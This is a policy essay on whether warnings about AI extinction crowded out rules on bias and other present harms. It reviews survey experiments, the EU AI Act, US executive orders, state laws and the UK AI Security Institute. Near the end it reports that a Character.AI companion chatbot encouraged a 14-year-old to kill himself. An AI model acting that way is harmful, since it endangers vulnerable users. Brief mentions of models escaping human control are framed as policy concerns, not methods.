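Only the 0.42-point drop in the May experiment supports the critics, and it did not recur. The published June figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3, so a fall of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely in that sample. In every group, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought the present harms more likely.

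The experiments are large and give fairly convincing evidence about what individuals worry about. But people can report more worry about everything at once on a rating scale, while a legislature has a limited number of hearing days. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas and funding.

### A book talk and a ranking of messages

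In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 89 of about 180 people in the audience answered the same questions before and after the talk. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

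The shift in the median is smaller than it sounds, because respondents had to choose one of seven ranges and the median moved up by one range. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer. People who knew little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. There was no control group, the speaker was one of the paper's two authors, and the audience had chosen to attend. Before the talk, 93% already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence that extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

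In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages about AI would make people act, for instance by signing a petition. They tested 18 messages on six themes with 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last.

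The method makes people choose between messages, so they can't call everything important. But it measures only relative appeal, so the worst message might still persuade many people and the best might persuade hardly anyone. The study also didn't test whether any message led people to act. A theme's score depends on the messages chosen to represent it, and one badly received message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. Trippenbach and colleagues tested slogans rather than arguments because they wanted to find out how to mobilise the public, but that is no reason to reject the ranking.

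### Vivid scenarios

Unlike a slogan, a film such as *Slaughterbots* works by making a distant danger feel real. Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *The As-If Machine*. Participants described their lives, and an AI system used their answers to start a story about them, which they continued with the system's suggestions. In the first experiment (1,007 people), the story had the participant waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts in research training. In the second (894 people), a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's daily life. One comparison group read a ready-made story on the same issue. Another used the same software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

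In both experiments, the personal story made the danger feel closer than the ready-made one did, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations. Its effect on policy views varied much more. Compared with the ready-made story, it raised support for science funding by 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 56th, and support for satellite security by 0.54, enough to move them to about the 71st. Compared with unrelated writing, the gain for science funding was not statistically significant, and it came almost entirely from people who knew little about the subject.

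Neither topic was AI risk, and a film can't be tailored to each viewer. Still, the results show that a story can make a danger feel real without changing what people want done about it. They also suggest that a popular account has the most influence while its subject is new, which would help explain why legislators in states without an AI law were more likely to open the emails.

### The race and the other options

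GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) reports a survey experiment that gave Americans different arguments about an AI arms race with China. Most of the arguments had little effect on opinions. Many respondents wanted the United States both to invest more in military AI and to cooperate with China, and did not see the two as mutually exclusive.

More recent polls ask people to weigh the AI race against safety rules. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a race. But only 9% told Gallup that the government should develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer safety rules, and in April 2026 a majority told Change Research they would prefer stricter rules even if China might take the lead. So belief in the race does not turn into support for deregulation, at least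 when the question mentions the tradeoff, which politicians who invoke the race seldom do.

Support for a policy can depend as much on the alternatives offered as on how the policy is described. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely voters, 57% would ban a local data centre if the alternative was one built under no AI-specific rules, compared with 38% if the alternative came with safeguards. While 82% wanted companies to prove that they could control an AI cleverer than people before building one, 21% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's when the other option was mandatory standards. Supporters of the Sanders bill could quote the higher figure and its opponents the lower one. The pollster favours regulation, and its questions mentioned bioweapons and loss of control when describing the standards, which probably increased support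 for that option.

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reduces this problem by randomly varying several features of a proposal and asking people in seven countries to judge the different versions. They generally preferred safety to innovation, public rules to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones. That suggests a fairly stable preference for oversight, which framing may strengthen or weaken but probably did not create.

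### From a message to a clause

None of this shows that a framing has changed a law. Schiff and Schiff measured the first few minutes of an office's attention, and years of drafting and bargaining can follow before a vote. Most of the survey experiments asked people for their opinions right after they had read something. In experiments on other political issues, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman found that the effects of a frame often fade within weeks, and that people who hear competing frames tend to go with the stronger argument or return to the values they started with. A senator who hears "arms race" from one witness and "extinction" from the next is more like the people who heard competing frames than like a volunteer who reads five matching headlines.

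A better study could build on Adam Zelizer's briefings of about 75 members of a southern state legislature. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how he prepared briefings on 16 real bills and gave each legislator four of them, picked at random, so he could compare the positions of members who had and had not been briefed on the same bill. For AI, researchers could send legislators one of three briefings before the drafting season. All would contain the same facts about, say, a hiring tool, but one would describe it as a black box, another as biased and the third in plain technical terms. A fourth group would receive no briefing.

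The outcomes would be whether legislators sponsored a bill, which duties it contained, how they amended it and how they voted. The voting data can be obtained. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi describes matching 181 state AI bills from the years up to 2022 to individual members' votes. To trace wording, each briefing could include an accurate phrase that appears nowhere else. If that phrase turned up only in bills from one group, a source shared by all the groups could not explain it.

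Legislators take cues from one another, a subject of Zelizer's *Legislating while Learning* (2018), so a briefing given to one member may reach a colleague in the comparison group. To avoid this, researchers would need to assign whole committees or chambers to the same version of the briefing, which leaves fewer units to compare.

The other problem is that few offices write AI bills. Suppose 2% of offices would introduce one anyway, and that a story raised this share by 34%, as much as it raised engagement with the emails. With 3,650 offices in each group, those sent the story would introduce 98 bills and the others 73. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 18, just short of the usual standard for significance, and assigning whole chambers to each group would make the result even less certain. The study would be easier to run now because states consider far more AI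 bills than they did in 2021, but it would probably have to cover several sessions.

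## Did talk of extinction crowd out bias and other present harms?

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading about extinction did not make people care less about the harms AI already causes. Legislatures could still respond differently, because committee work on rogue AI leaves less time for issues such as hiring software.

### The argument

Critics of the extinction warnings argue that legislators can easily put off complaints about biased software, because it mostly harms people with few lobbyists, such as defendants, welfare claimants and job applicants. Warnings about superintelligence, they say, suit the companies that sell AI, because they make the products sound powerful, place the harm in the future and make the companies' engineers the obvious experts to consult. Legislators who have passed a law on catastrophes may also feel that they have dealt with AI.

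Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two co-authors made an early version of this argument in March 2023, in a reply to the pause letter. They said the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and flooding the internet with synthetic media. In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argued that the pursuit of AGI grew out of a family of utopian ideologies, and that its language of safety helps companies escape responsibility. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that predictions of doom are another kind of hype, because doomsayers and salesmen both exaggerate what the software can do. Their low opinion of the software looks less accurate now than when they wrote, but the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms does not depend on it.

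The most systematic evidence comes from Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. They collected 167 academic papers on the harms of large AI models and sorted the harms into 14 categories, from discrimination to environmental damage. Many of the papers were about bias, but Domínguez Hernández and colleagues conclude that policymakers concentrated on speculative catastrophes because of the extinction statement and its press coverage.

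The review shows that researchers have documented present harms thoroughly. It covers academic papers, not government records, so it can't show what governments neglected. As evidence of that neglect, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues cite the Bletchley summit and the G7's work on AI. They are mostly right about Bletchley, whose declaration mentions fairness and "bias mitigation" briefly before turning to the most capable models. The G7's code of conduct is a weaker example, since it lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that developers should assess.

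People who worry about both kinds of harm reply that one law can cover both, and that both call for testing, disclosure and outside audits, but the remedies overlap less in practice. New York City's auditors compare selection rates for men and women, which requires an employer's records and some arithmetic. Testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen requires biologists and close access to the model. A legislature can reuse legal provisions, such as rules on auditors' independence, but the two kinds of testing need different staff. A law that covers only models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations also won't apply to a program as simple as COMPAS.

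If talk of extinction displaced rules on bias, those rules should have been weakened or dropped when and where safety rules advanced. There should also be evidence that people justified the change by calling extinction the greater danger, or at least that safety advocates were among those who asked for it.

### The EU's two layers

The EU's AI Act contains rules of both kinds. Boine, in *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, describes it as two layers. The older layer covers "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit and policing, and Boine compares the list to a catalogue of earlier scandals, including COMPAS and a résumé screener that Amazon abandoned after it learned to mark down the word "women's". The newer layer dates from the months after ChatGPT appeared, when legislators needed rules for general-purpose models quickly. They turned to AI safety researchers, who had followed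 OpenAI for years and suggested using computing power as a proxy for risk.

Legislators added the newer layer without removing the older one, and Boine calls the two "not necessarily incompatible". Since then, however, their fortunes have differed:

| Rules in the AI Act | Original start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
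| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent | Not in the 2024 act | December 2026 |

The rules inspired by fear of powerful models apply today, but most of the rules inspired by biased software do not. On dates alone the critics seem to be right, though the delay has little to do with talk of extinction. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the latter, attributes the delay to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. According to the European Parliament's research service, the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the high-risk standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had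 published only one of the standards, on quality management.

Business groups wanted the delay. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, reports that telecoms companies wanted a longer one than the Commission had proposed, and that CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, suggested the two dates that are now law. The Commission estimated that the later timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. Consumer and digital rights groups objected. The AI package is also one of ten "simplification" packages that the Council of the EU lists, on subjects that include farming, chemicals, defence and cars, and companies' reasons for wanting simpler chemicals law have nothing to do with superintelligence. Parliament's committees backed the AI package by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, Agence Europe reported. It still disappointed some critics of the act. Raposo (2026),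 in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, had wanted lighter duties for high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real".

The same regulation postponed the duty to correct bias but strengthened two protections against present harms. It banned AI systems that produce intimate images of real people without their consent or sexual images of children, and the European Commission now lists this as the act's ninth prohibited practice. It also let more organisations use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to look for bias. The act had previously given this permission only to makers of high-risk systems. Organisations that use these systems, such as banks and city councils, now have it too, where strictly necessary.

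The Code of Practice for general-purpose models provides better evidence of displacement. The first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks that companies should assess. The final version requires every signatory to assess four specific risks. Loss of control is still one of them, but discrimination is not, although companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for other risks. The drafters could have cited a legal reason for the change, because the act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and a small, old model can discriminate as readily as a new one. But they could also have kept discrimination on the list, because the act's recital mentions it as an example. The change is what the critics predict, though it doesn't prove that one risk replaced the other.

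The difference in drafting speed also gives the critics some support. Independent experts wrote the Code in less than a year, while the standards for high-risk systems are still mostly unfinished after three and a half years. The Code was easier to write because it concerns a few large companies, while the standards must serve makers of products as different as exam software and medical devices. Still, the Commission could have asked for a temporary code on hiring tools and didn't.

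### The two halves of Biden's order

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed five months after the extinction statement, suggests that the warnings had not pushed bias aside in Washington. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) counted 150 requirements in the order and assigned 23 of them, or 15%, to safety and security. Equity and civil rights were also among the subjects with the most requirements. The text published by the White House commits the administration to "advancing equity and civil rights" and mentions discrimination in hiring, housing and healthcare.

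Stanford HAI found that 90% of the requirements in the 2023 executive order's safety section had a fixed date, compared with 64% in the civil rights section. Deadlines matter because agencies had carried out a considerably higher share of the tasks with deadlines than of those without in earlier AI orders. Part of the gap exists because an agency can finish a report on bioweapons but has to keep enforcing civil rights law. The safety section also had more force over companies. Harris and Jaikaran (2024), in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*, note that it used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president demand information from industry, to make developers report on their most powerful models. The civil rights section mostly gave instructions to agencies.

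But "safety" in the order seldom meant extinction. Harris and Jaikaran list 27 requirements in that section, which fall into these groups:

| Subject | Requirements |
|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure and federal computer security | 7 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA | 6 |
| Reporting on powerful models and on foreign customers of cloud services | 4 |
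| Labelling and detecting AI-made content | 4 |
| Testing, openly released models, release of federal data, and a national security memorandum | 6 |

Labelling fake images and much of the work on computer security address present harms. Only a few of the 27 requirements would have helped officials notice a model escaping human control. The order therefore gave national security more urgency than civil rights, but it did not neglect civil rights out of fear of superintelligence.

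### Who removed the bias rules

On 20 January 2025 President Trump revoked the whole order, including its safety and civil rights sections. The White House text of the revocation lists dozens of Biden's actions, starting with an order on racial equity unrelated to AI. The next day Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register (2025), accusing government, companies and universities of "dangerous, demeaning, and immoral race- and sex-based preferences". The budget office's 2024 memo on AI in federal agencies is also no longer in force, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. It had required agencies to check for discrimination in systems that affect people's rights.

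The administration did keep some of the safety work. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 asked the government to test the most capable models for national security risks, but it also told the standards agency NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. The order against "woke AI" came out the same day. The officials who dropped this bias concern objected to diversity policy itself, and they would presumably have removed those references even if nobody had ever written about superintelligence.

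In the states, opponents of bias rules mostly talked about cost. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in March 2025, arguing that it would burden the industry and reduce employment. Texas legislators started with a bill similar to Colorado's and ended that June with a much narrower act. It forbids building or using AI systems with the intent to discriminate, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. Colorado repealed its own law after pressure from business and from Trump.

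The order of events in Congress is evidence that talk of extinction did not crowd out work on bias. The Algorithmic Accountability Act failed in 2019 and stalled again in 2022, before the extinction warnings. Congress has not passed a law on frontier models either, so safety bills may have taken time from bias bills but nothing else. None of the Senate's six "Oversight of AI" hearings was devoted to bias in hiring, lending or policing, though two concerned other present harms, to journalism and to elections.

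The evidence from California is less clear. In September 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the law on catastrophic risk. The following month he vetoed a bill to restrict the use of software in disciplining and firing workers. A critic could fairly suspect that signing the first made the veto politically easier. Newsom said the bill would burden employers who used harmless tools, an objection to breadth that businesses raise against almost any rule. Illinois has adopted both kinds of law. Its act forbidding employers to use AI in ways that discriminate took effect in January 2026, and the governor signed the frontier-model act in July.

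The two camps also face some of the same opponents. The moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025 threatened both bias rules and rules for frontier models, and civil rights groups and AI safety groups campaigned against it.

One opponent of a bias law, Elon Musk, does come from the extinction camp. He signed the pause letter and publicly supported SB 1047, California's first attempt at a law on catastrophic harms. But when his company xAI sued over Colorado's bias law, it objected to the law's vagueness and did not argue that legislators should worry about extinction instead.

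### Britain's institute changes its name

The UK's AI Safety Institute is the clearest case of a public body that stopped focusing on bias but kept working on catastrophic risks. When Rishi Sunak set it up in 2023, he said it would study all the risks, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme, as The Independent recalled. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and his department announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

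In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's work on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and matched what the public expected of it. Other parts of his department would deal with bias, through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on "AI assurance", or ways of checking that AI systems are trustworthy. Fortune (2025) reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted its focus had been on security "from the start". His claim is hard to reconcile with Sunak's description, although it may accurately describe how the staff spent their time.

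The difference in funding supports the critics. The taskforce that became the institute had £100 million, while the Fairness Innovation Challenge opened in October 2023 with up to £400,000. The comparison is rough, because Britain's equality and data protection regulators also work on bias, and testing large models costs more than a small grant programme. But the gap is too wide for those differences to explain fully. Without the warnings of 2023, the Treasury might not have spent the £100 million on bias, but it would probably not have set up a well-funded new institute and then dropped bias from the institute's work.

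Kyle's reasons suggest more influence from the security services than from extinction campaigners. The institute would work with the Home Office on fraud and child sexual abuse, which are both present harms. He did cite Yoshua Bengio's warning that danger might come from the models themselves, but only near the end. The announcement came days after J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, told an AI summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the future, and *Fortune* found Kyle's remarks similar. The institute dropped the word "safety" from its name as well as its work on bias.

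Specialists on social harms objected. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, led the complaints in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute (2025) criticised the turn towards defence and argued that the most advanced models are themselves a security risk because they are vulnerable to cyberattack.

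### Three visions

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, offer a wider explanation for such choices. They divide the debate into three groups, each with its own vision of the future, and analyse one text from each:

- Existential-risk proponents expect a machine that people cannot control and want governments to be able to halt its development. Their text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the group that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded.
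- Accelerationists expect technology and free markets to solve nearly every problem and see regulation as the main danger. Their text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the investor Marc Andreessen.
- Critical scholars think AI will entrench today's inequalities unless the people it harms gain power over it. Their text comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare the three groups' pictures of the future, values, views of science and beliefs about how much people can still change. They find that each group treats the future as nearly settled unless governments adopt its remedy. They argue that this narrows the choices policymakers consider, and they recommend judging rules by observed results instead.

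The scheme fits parts of the record. Boine's two layers correspond roughly to the critical scholars and the existential-risk proponents. Trump's 2025 orders on AI are consistent with the accelerationists' dislike of regulation, and Andreessen's firm lobbied against SB 1047 and for federal limits on state laws. This also supports the view that the strongest opposition to bias rules came from people who opposed safety rules too.

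The scheme fits the laws themselves less well. No government has adopted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand for a global off switch. Gebru's institute defends the right to refuse harmful technology altogether in its research philosophy, whereas the AI Act allows high-risk hiring software on the market once it meets certain standards. That approach comes from product safety law, which none of the three groups wrote. Oldenburg and Papyshev credit the British institute with work on bias, which Kyle had already ruled out. They acknowledge that they can't say how such visions reach policymakers. The scheme also has no place for officials who think mainly about weapons and crime, for conservatives who oppose diversity policy, or for Musk, who fears superintelligence and whose company fights bias rules.

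Legislators had prepared for biased classifiers and runaway machines, but some harms fit neither description. Boine's example is the companion chatbot, a program that plays a friend or lover. One 14-year-old killed himself after a character on the service Character.AI, with which he had formed a romantic attachment, encouraged him to. Such programs need far less computing power than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and they do not make decisions about jobs or loans, so neither layer of the AI Act clearly covers the danger. California passed a law on companion chatbots in the autumn of 2025, and Newsom signed it two weeks after SB 53.
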